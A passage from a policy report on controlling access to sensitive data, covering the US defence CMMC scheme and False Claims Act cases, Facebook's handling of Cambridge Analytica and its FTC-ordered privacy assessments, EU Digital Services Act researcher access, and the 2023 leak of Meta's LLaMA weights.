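The department allows an organisation that falls short on some requirements to hold a Level 2 certificate with conditional status, provided it has a plan to correct the gaps and does so within 180 days. Allowing this time is sensible for a missing document but less so for a fault that an attacker could use, which is presumably why the rules limit what an organisation may postpone.

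CMMC certificates are also tied to an older version of the standard, the second revision of NIST SP 800-171, from 2020. NIST published a third revision in May 2024, but the department had not adopted it by the time of GAO's report. Updating assessors' training materials and examinations after a change could take up to a year.

The longest gap in the scheme comes after the assessment. A certificate lasts three years, and the organisation's status lapses if it fails to affirm each year that it still complies. But the organisation makes this affirmation itself, so an outside assessor may not notice a new cloud provider or the departure of a security manager until the next assessment. Davies similarly criticised CMMC, saying it should focus less on assessments at a single point in time.

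Some checks can run more continuously. GAO describes free services from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, that scan a contractor's internet-facing systems for weaknesses or imitate an attack on its internal network. More than 1,300 participants used the scanning service in August 2025. Such tests can find an unpatched server within days, but they can't show whether staff have shared a password or an approved user has taken files home.

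A security certificate also does not show what researchers do with the information, so it would not have exposed Bryan Pesta's misuse of NIH data. The defence scheme aims to stop outsiders from stealing information, so a data holder worried about misuse by approved researchers would need other controls.

### How the False Claims Act turns a false score into a debt

While outside assessments are on hold, honest self-assessment depends more on the False Claims Act. The Act lets the US government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits false claims for payment, plus a penalty for each false claim.

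In this example, a university laboratory must meet the 110 requirements under a defence contract. Its director reports a score of 110 while knowing that the laboratory has never written a security plan, then invoices the department every month. The government could argue that each invoice was a false claim because the laboratory implied that it was complying with the contract when it was not. The government would also have to show that the missing security mattered to the decision to pay.

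"Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A director who deliberately avoided finding out about the problem would therefore still be liable, but one who misread a technical requirement in good faith should not be.

Private individuals can sue under the Act on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered. This gives a laboratory's computer administrator a financial reason to expose a false score. The administrator sees how people work every day, so may know far more than an assessor who visits once every three years. Several of the other cases of misuse also emerged from tips and complaints by people outside the data holder. Whistleblowing is less dependable in a very small laboratory, where the person who wrote the false score may be the only one who understands it.

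The Justice Department pursues such cases under its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes one against ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which make defence and aerospace equipment, over work for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The department announced on 3 November 2026 that the companies would pay $13 million.

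The government alleged that, between January 2018 and October 2024, the companies claimed payment while knowing they did not meet their contracts' security requirements. For long periods, they allegedly had no proper system security plans. The government also accused them of submitting inaccurate assessments, leaving required controls incomplete, and storing protected engineering documents with a cloud provider without making sure it met federal standards. The settlement resolved these allegations without a trial, so no court decided whether they were true.

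The government did not allege that anyone had attacked the companies' systems or stolen information. The companies were supplying equipment, but the government had also paid for its information to be protected, so it had arguably lost something even without a theft. A contractor that saves money on security takes a risk with information that belongs to someone else. If the government had to wait for a proven theft, a contractor with poor records might benefit, because it would be less able to tell that a theft had happened.

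The case also shows how slow this kind of enforcement can be. The alleged failures lasted nearly seven years, and the settlement came two years after they ended. An outside assessment in 2018 would probably have found the missing security plans. But the cloud problem allegedly lasted from February 2023 to October 2024. If an assessor had given the companies a three-year certificate in January 2023, the problem could have begun and ended before the next assessment. The threat of a lawsuit still applies between assessments.

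Damages on this scale are much harsher than the action plans that usually follow NHS England's audits. They may also frighten careful organisations. Cummings says relying more on self-assessment would expose universities to considerable litigation risk even when they were trying hard to comply. EDUCAUSE asked the department for a "safe harbor" to protect organisations that had followed published guidance and documented reasonable care.

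The knowledge requirement already gives honest universities some protection, though only after they have paid lawyers to defend them. A safe harbour would spare them some of that expense, but it would reward good record-keeping, and EDUCAUSE's main complaint is that universities already spend too much on records. It might also protect an organisation that appeared careful in its records but had not secured its computers. An outside certificate has a similar advantage, because a university that has passed an independent assessment can cite it as evidence of good faith.

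### Restricting who may receive bulk data

The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive personal data, 28 CFR Part 202, addresses the separate risk that large collections of Americans' personal data will reach countries the government considers hostile. The rule lists China and five other countries, and NIH uses the same list for its ban on recipients.

A recipient can pass a security check but fail a country restriction, or the reverse. A hospital in Shanghai could meet all 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 and still be barred from NIH's repositories because it is in China. An American laboratory with weak security would pass the country test, although a foreign intelligence service might find it easier to break into that laboratory than to apply for the data.

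A country test costs a small laboratory with no foreign partners little, since it needs no assessor. If a laboratory's main collaborator is in Beijing, the test may end the project, however much the laboratory spends on security. A researcher can also defeat the test by faking an affiliation, as happened at NIH, and a security certificate for the American university would not expose the deception.

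## Facebook and Cambridge Analytica: deletion certificates and outside privacy assessments

Facebook once gave outside developers access to its users' data with far fewer checks than NIH or the US Defense Department applies. In 2014 an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, used that access to collect data about tens of millions of people for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. When Facebook found out, it accepted signed statements from those involved that they had deleted the data, but Cambridge Analytica's statement was wrong. Around the same time, an accounting firm assessed Facebook's privacy controls under an order of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, and concluded that they worked.

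### How the app collected the data

From 2008, an app on Facebook could ask a user for permission to read the user's profile and some of their friends' data. The friends did not have to agree. Unless they had changed their privacy settings, the app could collect their names, birth dates, home cities and the pages they had liked. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would end this access to friends' data, but the FTC notes that the company let existing apps keep it for another year.

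Cambridge Analytica had no existing app. The Information Commissioner's Office gives the fullest account of how the company found someone who did in *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018). The company first approached David Stillwell, a Cambridge University researcher whose personality quiz had already gathered a large Facebook dataset for academic purposes. Stillwell refused, citing data protection. Kogan, who also had links to the university, had an older app of his own and offered to do the work. He set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR), and relaunched the app as "thisisyourdigitallife" with new terms. A survey firm then paid people less than a dollar each to log in and take a personality test.

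Facebook had a chance to stop Kogan before the sale. According to the ICO (2020), he asked on 6 May 2014 to keep his extended access for research after the one-year grace period. Facebook refused because granting the request would breach its terms, but it did not remove the access his app already had. About a month later, GSR signed a contract to sell the data, or models built from it, to SCL Elections, part of the group that traded as Cambridge Analytica.

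Estimates of how many people were affected differ. The ICO counts about 300,000 app users, and Facebook estimated that the app collected data about up to 87 million people, including users' friends. The FTC (2019) gives 250,000 to 270,000 users and 50 to 65 million friends. By either count, each person who took the test exposed the data of a few hundred others on average. Cambridge Analytica eventually received data or personality scores for about 30 million American voters, which it matched to voter records by name, date of birth and location.

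Facebook's terms forbade developers from passing on data as Kogan did. Developers could use the data to improve people's experience of an app, but not commercially. These rules resembled the purpose limits and sharing bans in research contracts, but came with much less review. The ICO concluded that Facebook had failed to make suitable checks on apps and developers.

### Who signed the deletion certificates

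Facebook learned of the transfer from press coverage in December 2015. It removed Kogan's app and, according to Facebook (2018), demanded certificates of destruction from him and everyone he had given data to. It did not tell the affected users. It also left Cambridge Analytica's parent company on its platform until 2018, according to an ICO statement quoted by Out-Law News. Facebook continued to describe misuse of its users' data in its reports to investors as something that might happen. It later paid $100 million to settle charges by the SEC, the US securities regulator, that those reports were misleading.

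Facebook took more than a year to collect the certificates. Kogan signed his as part of a settlement in November 2016. Alexander Nix, then Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, signed for SCL in about April 2017, 16 months after Facebook had learned of the transfer. The ICO suspects that campaigners used some of the data, or models based on it, in the US presidential election of November 2016, about five months before Nix signed.

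The third signatory was Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee who later became the main whistleblower. His company, Eunoia Technologies, had also received data. A parliamentary committee published all three certificates in May 2018. Business Insider India's *Facebook's scramble to clean up the Cambridge Analytica data scandal laid bare* (2018) describes Nix's and Wylie's as "fairly rudimentary". Each man stated that the data was no longer in any storage "under my direct or influential control". That wording does not cover copies that a colleague had passed to someone else.

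Kogan's certificate came with 15 more pages of settlement terms. A confidentiality clause stopped him from discussing the settlement when he gave evidence to the committee. Facebook could recover $25,000 if he broke the terms. The secrecy protected Facebook's reputation but made it less likely that someone who knew of a surviving copy of the data would hear about the certificates and contradict them.

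### What Cambridge Analytica had deleted

Facebook apparently inspected none of the signatories' computers before 2018. The ICO later reconstructed much of what happened at SCL from emails and interviews with former staff. In early 2016, staff searched the servers for keywords and deleted what they found. Around the time Nix signed, in April 2017, they ran scripts that deleted more data from linked databases and backups, including a database called "kogan_import".

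The certificate may therefore have done some good, because staff seem to have carried out the second round of deletion to support it. But the second round also shows how much the first had missed. Emails recovered by the ICO show that staff were trying to establish whether they had deleted the data and were confused about how well the process had worked. Nix could have signed in good faith and still been wrong, much as the contractor in Warrington could have been when its laptops kept hidden copies of patient data.

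In March 2018, *Channel 4 News* obtained a cache of the data from a source at Cambridge Analytica. When the ICO searched the company's offices that month, it found disorganised computer systems and passwords on Post-it notes. It concluded that the company, despite its assurances, had not deleted all the Facebook data in time. Investigators also found data that appeared to come from GSR and Cambridge Analytica in several people's Gmail accounts, and evidence that someone had shared data with staff at the universities of Cambridge and Toronto.

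In 2026, hundreds of institutions had not confirmed to UK Biobank that they had deleted its data. Facebook did receive confirmations, but it was not much better informed about whether the data had been deleted. A list of storage locations and deletion methods would have given Facebook specific claims to check. NHS England's auditors later found this detail missing at UK Biobank.

Cambridge Analytica could also have deleted the original data but kept what it had learned from it. Its data scientists had built models for targeting voters, and employees told the ICO that some of these might have survived. Facebook's *Questions for the Record* (2018), its written answers to a US Senate committee, states that the certificates covered anything derived from the data. If such models survived, Cambridge Analytica's certificate would have been false even if the company had deleted every profile. The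 FTC later ordered the company to delete the data and everything developed from it, according to MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds*. NIH's rule on models trained on genomic data is based on a similar idea.

The models may have been less valuable than the company claimed. The ICO found that the company mostly used standard, freely available software and that its staff doubted the accuracy of the predictions. These findings make a large effect on voters less likely, but they don't affect whether the deletion certificate was true.

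### Why the ICO stopped Facebook's audit

On 19 March 2018 Facebook announced in *Pursuing Forensic Audits to Investigate Cambridge Analytica Claims* (2018) that it had hired Stroz Friedberg, a digital forensics firm, to audit Cambridge Analytica. Cambridge Analytica had agreed to give the auditors access to its servers and systems. They were in its London office that evening when the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) asked them to stop, and they did.

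The ICO had demanded access to Cambridge Analytica's records on 7 March and was now seeking a warrant because the company had missed the deadline. *Facebook kicked out of Cambridge Analytica offices by UK government agency* reports that Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, warned that Facebook's search could "potentially compromise a regulatory investigation". Her concern seems well founded. If the audit had gone ahead, a firm paid by Facebook would have handled the evidence before the regulator did. Even a careful examination can disturb evidence, and Facebook's own conduct was also in question.

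The ICO searched the office on the night of 23 March, from 8pm to 3am. At one location, investigators found servers that someone had disconnected and physically damaged. Facebook told the Senate committee in October 2018 that it was still waiting to do its own audit, because the ICO had the only known copy of Cambridge Analytica's systems.

Facebook had therefore waited too long to audit Cambridge Analytica. In December 2015, when no regulator was preparing a search, it could have made an inspection a condition of letting the firm stay on its platform. By March 2018, its auditors were competing with a criminal and regulatory inquiry for access to the same machines.

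The ICO had regulatory powers that Facebook lacked, but it also struggled to establish what data had survived. It reviewed 31 servers, 42 laptops and other computers, and 700 terabytes of data, and wrote its final account only in October 2020. Some devices were encrypted or damaged, and investigators could not always tell whether a file had come from Kogan's app. The ICO eventually required the people and organisations it had contacted to certify that they had deleted what they held. Its powers backed these certificates, but they were still statements by the people who had held the data.

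Penalties fell mostly on Facebook. The ICO fined it £500,000, the maximum under the law at the time, and Facebook paid in November 2019 without admitting liability. Cambridge Analytica had gone into administration, a British insolvency procedure, in May 2018. The ICO would have fined it heavily, but decided not to because the money would only have come from its creditors. The ICO's account reports no fine for Nix, though he is disqualified from being a company director for seven years. A contract that threatens damages would have had the same problem with a recipient that had no money left.

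### What PwC assessed

Facebook had reached a settlement with the FTC in 2011, before Kogan's project. The settlement became a final order in 2012 and required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC for the assessments.

PwC's *Independent Assessor's Report on Facebook's Privacy Program* (2018) became public, with heavy redactions, after the scandal broke. It covers 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017, the period in which Facebook discovered the transfer, removed the app and obtained Kogan's certificate. PwC nevertheless concluded that Facebook's controls had operated with "sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected users' privacy.

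MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* reports that PwC based its opinion on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", which means Facebook's own description of its controls. In its previous assessment, which covered the two years to February 2015, PwC (2018) described testing the controls by questioning staff, observing their work and inspecting records. But such tests can only show that a company does what it has described, so a company can pass even if its description omits a risk.

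Facebook's answers to the Senate suggest that this is roughly what happened. Facebook said its programme had more than 40 controls, some meant to make developers get users' consent and follow its terms. It said the programme "does not function to flag specific incidents such as Cambridge Analytica". If an assessor had picked 50 apps and checked that each developer had accepted the terms and that each app asked users for permission, Kogan's app could have passed, since its users did click to authorise it. The breach came later and outside Facebook's systems, when GSR put the results on a file-sharing site for Cambridge Analytica to collect.

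PwC could still have learned of the breach from Facebook, but CBS News notes that the published report does not make clear whether Facebook disclosed it. If PwC did not know, its favourable opinion is better evidence of Facebook's lack of candour than of poor work by PwC. If PwC knew and still found the controls effective, it must have regarded a transfer affecting tens of millions of people as consistent with an effective programme. This would be more damaging to PwC, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to tell which happened.

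Facebook maintained that it had complied with the order. It argued that the FTC had known since before 2012 that apps could collect friends' data, and that the order did not require the company to report incidents like this one. The order was weak on reporting, because the FTC relied on an assessment every two years to learn about problems that Facebook could withhold between assessments.

### How the 2019 settlement changed the assessor's role

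In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty and a new order, which a federal court approved the following year. The order's rules for the assessor, summarised in the announcement (FTC, 2019), address several of the weaknesses in PwC's assessment. The rule on incidents in the table comes from a law firm's summary, Hunton's *Update FTC Announces Record Breaking Facebook Settlement Order*.

| Weakness in the earlier assessment | Rule in the 2019 order |
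|---|---|
| PwC judged the programme that Facebook's management had described | The assessor must gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on management's statements |
| Facebook may not have told PwC about the transfer | Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and must send it and the FTC a record of any incident affecting 500 or more users within 30 days of discovery |
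| Facebook engaged the firm that assessed it | Facebook still selects the assessor, but the FTC approves the choice and can remove the assessor |

The assessor also reports every quarter to a privacy committee of independent directors on Facebook's board, and meets it without management present. The committee can dismiss the assessor only if the FTC agrees. After an initial assessment, the assessor must examine the programme every two years for 20 years.

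The duty to report incidents would probably have made the most difference in 2015. The assessor and the FTC should then have heard about Cambridge Analytica within weeks, long before Nix signed anything. The requirement for independent testing is valuable too, but the assessor's job is to judge Facebook's programme. The assessor might find that Facebook rarely checks what developers do with data, but would be much less likely to find a particular file on a developer's server, for the same reason that NHS England's auditors could not see what was happening on UK Biobank recipients' computers.

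Facebook still chooses the assessor, and presumably pays it, so the assessor has the same reason to be lenient as the private assessors in the defence department's scheme. But the FTC can remove the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to satisfy the regulator too. The FTC could go further by choosing the assessor itself and billing Facebook, although it would then need staff to run the contract. It is hard to tell how far payment influenced PwC, because an unpaid firm with the same instructions and information might have reached the same conclusion.

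The order still uses self-attestation, but the person who signs has more at stake. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, must certify every quarter that the company complies with its privacy programme, and every year that it complies with the whole order. He can personally face civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate, which gives him a strong reason to ask his staff for evidence before he signs.

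Two of the five FTC commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, opposed the settlement. Hunton's *How Facebook's 5 Billion FTC Settlement Is Shaping Compliance* reports their view that neither the fine nor the new duties went far enough for a company that had broken an earlier order. Chopra objected in particular that the settlement gave Facebook's officers immunity for failing to ensure compliance with the 2012 order. Executives have less reason to fear personal penalties for a future false certificate if they expect the next settlement to excuse them as well.

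### The first assessment under the new order

The new assessor's first report, which covered six months, was more critical than PwC's. *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, by the regulatory news service MLex, describes the 230-page document, which MLex obtained from the FTC under freedom of information law. The assessor said Facebook was committed to rebuilding its privacy programme, but found "gaps and weaknesses" and "substantial" shortfalls that the company still had to address.

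Facebook presented the period more favourably. In September 2021, Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for products, wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the agreement with the FTC had already improved "virtually every aspect" of the company's approach to privacy (Protti, 2021). His claim and the assessor's findings could both be true, since a programme can improve a great deal and still fall short. But under the old arrangement, the public would have had mainly the company's account and a clean opinion.

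One early report is limited evidence. A new programme will inevitably have gaps after six months, so an assessor takes little risk by listing them. The assessor may find it harder to be as blunt after years of working with the same client. The order's timetable called for at least two further assessments by the end of 2026. The FTC can read these reports in full and act on them, but Facebook's users, and researchers who want to know whether the new rules work, can read only the unredacted parts. By contrast, anyone can read NHS England's findings about a university's training records.

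## The EU Digital Services Act: researcher access as a legal right

In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads on the platform. They had asked volunteers to install Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them and the reasons it gave for showing them. Facebook said the extension broke its terms on automated data collection, and cited its privacy duties under an FTC order. Within days an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

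Facebook had some reason to be cautious, because Cambridge Analytica's data had also come from a tool that users chose to install. But the New York researchers were examining how openly Facebook disclosed its political ads, so the company was deciding whether its own critics could continue. A data holder can use a termination clause to stop either a leak or an embarrassing study, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is doing. The problem rarely arises at NIH or UK Biobank, because a study of strokes does not embarrass the organisation that supplies the records, whereas much research on social media is about the company that holds the data.

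A platform can also end access for everyone at once. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that in 2023 Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API, an interface through which software can request data in bulk. Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed its widely used CrowdTangle tool the following year. By then the European Union had passed the Digital Services Act, whose Article 40 obliges the largest platforms to give researchers data.

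### Two routes to the data

Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission had designated 28 by the end of August 2026, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web. ChatGPT's extra duties begin in January 2027 and should include Article 40. Researchers may therefore get a legal route to data about one AI product before anyone sets up the similar gatekeepers some have proposed for AI models.

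The article treats public and non-public data differently, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Posts, likes and shares that anyone can see | What each user was shown; results of tests on the recommendation system |
| Who may apply | Independent researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers at universities and other research organisations |
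| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the platform's EU home country |
| In force since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Under both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, children or fundamental rights. Researchers who want non-public data may also study whether a platform's measures against these risks work, and they must publish their results free of charge. The law sets these permitted purposes, and a platform cannot narrow them by contract.

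### From application to access

A researcher applies for non-public data through an online portal run by the Commission. The application goes to the national regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, in either the researcher's country or the platform's home country. In both cases, the coordinator in the platform's home country decides. For most large platforms, this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Approval makes someone a "vetted researcher" for one project only, so a team has to apply again to study something else.

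The detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act. The coordinator has 80 working days (about 16 weeks) to decide on a project, and can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves the project, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which states what data the researchers need, how they will get access, and when access starts and ends. It also publishes an overview of the request, so other researchers can learn what to ask for.

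The platform can ask the coordinator to amend the request on two grounds. The first is that it does not have the data, for instance because encryption prevents it from reading users' messages. The second is that access would create a significant vulnerability in the security of its service or in its protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. The coordinator then considers whether the platform has substantiated the danger, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the planned conditions of access already deal with it. According to the delegated act, commercial considerations may justify tighter conditions but do not automatically justify refusal.

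If the platform still disagrees, it can request mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part, and the coordinator's decision stands if the two sides reach no agreement. The platform has five working days to ask for mediation, the parties have 20 to appoint a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last 40. With the initial 80, a researcher could wait 145 working days, or about 29 weeks, not counting the amendment request. The platform can also go to court at any point. In Ireland, according to Mondaq, it could challenge a reasoned request under the appeal routes in broadcasting law, within tight time limits.

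The coordinator can end access early if an investigation finds that the researcher no longer meets the conditions. Under Article 40(10), it must first let the researcher respond to its findings and to its plan to end access. If this procedure had applied in New York, Facebook could have complained, but it would have had to persuade a regulator, and the researchers could have responded before losing access. However, this process takes time, and if a researcher were selling data, the coordinator would want to stop access the same day. The delegated act does not provide for an emergency suspension like the one UK Biobank used in April 2026.

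### Security conditions that depend on the data

For each request, the coordinator chooses the means of access based on how sensitive the data is. The platform may send the researchers a file or let them retrieve data through an API. For more sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure research environment, run by the platform or by another organisation. A weekly count of deleted posts could probably be sent as a file, while a record of every video shown to 10,000 teenagers would need a secure environment.

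When setting conditions, the coordinator considers the researchers' encryption, backups, training, incident plans and plans for destroying the data. If the coordinator requires a secure environment, it must obtain documents attesting that the operator gives each researcher a separate login, logs access, and minimises the risk that anyone copies or removes data without permission. Minimising that risk presumably requires output checking, which UK Biobank lacked.

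This pre-access security audit is only a document review. The delegated act requires neither an inspection of the researchers' systems nor a deletion certificate, though the coordinator may make deletion a condition. If researchers receive a copy of the data, a coordinator that relied on their paperwork would know about as much about them as NHS England knew about UK Biobank's recipients.

The platform can suggest conditions but cannot impose its own. Unless the reasoned request includes such terms, the platform may not require researchers to delete data, refresh it or avoid standard analytical software where this might hinder the research. Platforms have used such terms elsewhere. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) reports that Meta and TikTok require researchers to delete content that the platforms later remove. This requirement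 protects users who have deleted a post, but it also makes it difficult to study what a platform took down or to repeat an earlier analysis.

The delegated act has no clause on who is liable if researchers leak the data. Data protection law still applies, and researchers must show their own legal basis for processing personal data, which suggests that a university would be responsible for a leak from its own servers. It is less clear who would be responsible for a leak from a secure environment that the platform runs. The researchers and the platform could settle this in a contract, and the coordinator can take proposed contract terms into account.

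### What the Commission decided about public data

Under the public-data route, the platform makes the first decision on an application, so the conflict of interest remains. The Commission supervises platforms but does not rule on individual applications. It looks for signs of systematic breaches and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A platform can avoid a fine by making binding commitments, as AliExpress did in June 2025. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access to public data.

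The European Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. Stravato Emes attributes €40 million of this to failures on researchers' access. X had accepted only 4.7% of the requests it received, according to Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, note that the access X offered researchers was equivalent to a service it sold to anyone who paid at least $5,000 a month. It is hard to explain on privacy grounds why X would sell the data to a company but refuse it to an election researcher.

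The Commission's reasons became public in January 2026, when Republicans on a US congressional committee released the decision and called it censorship. *Digital Services Act*, an analysis on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes the Commission's objections to X's practices. X had rejected applicants who could not prove that they would use the data only for research on systemic risks, which the Commission considered too strict because the same posts can answer many questions. The Commission also treated a wait of more than two months as undue delay. It held that platforms may not use their terms of service to ban eligible researchers from scraping public data (collecting it automatically from web pages).

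The scraping rule limits the kind of clause that Facebook used in 2021, though it might not have protected Ad Observer. The extension recorded ads as they appeared to individual users, and a platform could argue that these are not public as an ordinary post is. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in a September 2026 keynote that platforms and researchers still dispute what counts as public data, according to a summary in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

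Researchers have also sued for access. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International API access to public data, without quota limits, until the end of June, so that the group could study risks before Hungary's elections. The group had lost an earlier case over a German election because it waited too long to sue. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues say the new ruling confirms that researchers have a right to the data and can sue in their own country. EU courts have not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the Act, so courts in other countries may rule differently.

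On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's revised remedies. According to *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026), X promised free API access in generous volumes, faster vetting, and terms that expressly allow eligible researchers to scrape. Samuel doubts that the promises will last, because X made them under threat of daily penalties and is still fighting the decision against it in court. A tracker of researchers' correspondence with platforms had recorded no case of X granting direct access. Researchers who were refused are more likely to send in their emails, so the tracker probably exaggerates the failure rate, but the Commission's figure for the success rate is only 4.7%.

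### The first year of vetted access

National coordinators had received 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is about seven a month across the EU. Most applicants wanted social media data to study illegal content, advertising transparency, or AI features.

None of the applications had succeeded by 16 September, when Weller gave her keynote, so no vetted researcher had received any data in nearly eleven months. It is unclear whether the coordinators approved any before the end of the year. There is also no public count of how many they had refused and how many were still under review.

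*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a refused request for TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian presidential election, in which hidden influencer marketing had apparently helped some candidates. The team of two computer scientists and a lawyer asked for public posts that TikTok's API did not supply reliably, and for internal material such as reported content and moderation guidelines. They applied to the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish coordinator refused the request on 19 February 2026.

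The application failed on five of seven criteria. All three researchers worked full time at universities, but their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority, so they had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers. They had also said too little about their independence and security, why they needed the data for the chosen period, and how they would publish results without exposing personal data. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so they were better prepared than most applicants would be.

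Goanta and Iamnitchi admit that some of these faults were the team's own. The team had applied the standards of grant applications to a legal procedure, and had applied before the coordinators had published much guidance. But the team could have fixed a missing translation in a week, and Irish law, as set out in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), allows the regulator to ask applicants for more information before it decides. Weller described coordinators going through several rounds of questions with applicants, so coordinators may have become more forgiving since the first refusals.

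Applying takes a lot of work, which probably explains why there were so few applications. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. If several universities take part, they need contracts with one another that cover, among other things, who pays after a security incident. A study that compares platforms needs a separate application for each one. Researchers also have to specify the data they want without having seen it. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold to help with this, but Weller called the catalogues underdeveloped and superficial.

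Platforms also objected while the Commission was drafting the rules, arguing that their data was highly sensitive, that researchers would handle it negligently, and that the law should hold researchers accountable for mistakes. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data to customers. This is a good answer for public posts, as the X case shows, but a weaker one for individual viewing histories. The lack of a liability rule also leaves the platforms' concern partly unaddressed.

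### Whether a public gatekeeper removes the conflict of interest

Article 40(4) prevents the most obvious abuse by having a regulator decide on access. A platform can't reject a study because it expects embarrassing results, or end one by citing its own terms. If it objects, it has to give its reasons to a body that does not profit from its advertising. The New York researchers had none of these protections.

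Regulators also have reasons to be cautious, however. The public will blame a regulator for approving a project that ends in a leak, but few people will notice if a good study never takes place. The regulator must also defend its decisions in court against some of the world's richest companies. These pressures favour slow and demanding review, even when the regulator supports research. Ireland's regulator may face further pressure because the country benefits from hosting the platforms, though the published record contains no sign that this has influenced a decision.

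In the figures to September 2026, researchers had obtained no data through the regulators, while X had approved one request in twenty. The comparison is unfair to the regulators in one respect, because they were handling far more sensitive data under new rules. But it shows that independence from the platform was not enough to get researchers any data. The Commission considers two months too long for a platform to handle a request for public data, yet its own rules allow a coordinator almost four months for non-public data.

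Limited capacity seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Goanta and Iamnitchi note that coordinators have limited resources and that most of the work falls on one country. A public gatekeeper can handle far more than 49 applications. A committee in France examines nearly 750 requests a year for confidential government data and gives access to 579 sources, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*, a French report on a meeting in November 2026. But that committee mostly rules on data held by other public bodies, which it presumably knows well and which have less reason than platforms to resist. The Irish regulator has to judge claims about databases that only the platform's engineers understand.

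The platform also still has a stake in the outcome after approval, because it produces the data. Victor Alamercery, a Commission official, acknowledged at the same meeting that platforms supply the information used to document their risks. Errors or omissions could be serious. Stravato Emes cites studies in which platforms' research APIs left out about half of the content that users saw on Instagram's Explore feed, and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. Those APIs provide public data, and a researcher given internal records would have even less to check them against.

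The operator of a secure environment has to log researchers' activity for later audits. If the platform is the operator, it could see which questions its critics are asking months before they publish. A coordinator could avoid this by using its power under the delegated act to require an outside operator for studies that might embarrass the platform.

Alamercery suggested checking internal data against other sources, such as advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents. Researchers can also use scraped data or data donated by users, as Ad Observer did, and the platform does not choose what these include. If a regulator approved access to a platform's files but left researchers unable to collect their own evidence, they would get the platform's account more easily but still have little means of checking it.

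## Released model weights: licences after the files have been copied

A researcher who has an AI model's weights can run the model on their own computers, question it as often as they like and retrain it. The developer cannot stop an unwelcome study by closing the researcher's account. It also gives up most of its control over the model, because it can set terms for the copies but cannot see or recall them. UK Biobank is in the same position with the data that scientists downloaded before 2024.

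Developers of "open-weight" models let anyone download the weights, usually under a published licence. Meta, which made some of the best-known of these models, at first chose who could receive the weights.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that smaller models would help researchers who lacked large computing systems. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, people at research institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could request the model if they agreed to a non-commercial licence. CyberScoop reports that Meta said it would approve researchers case by case. UK Biobank had a similar procedure before it moved to a platform.

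A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down. People soon put copies on GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

Most of these people had never agreed to Meta's licence. If an approved researcher leaked the files, Meta could have pursued that person for breach of contract, but it would first have had to identify them. UK Biobank could trace its leaks because it gives each project different identifiers. A developer could try something similar by giving each recipient a slightly different copy of the weights. That might identify the source of a leak, but it would not remove the copies already made.

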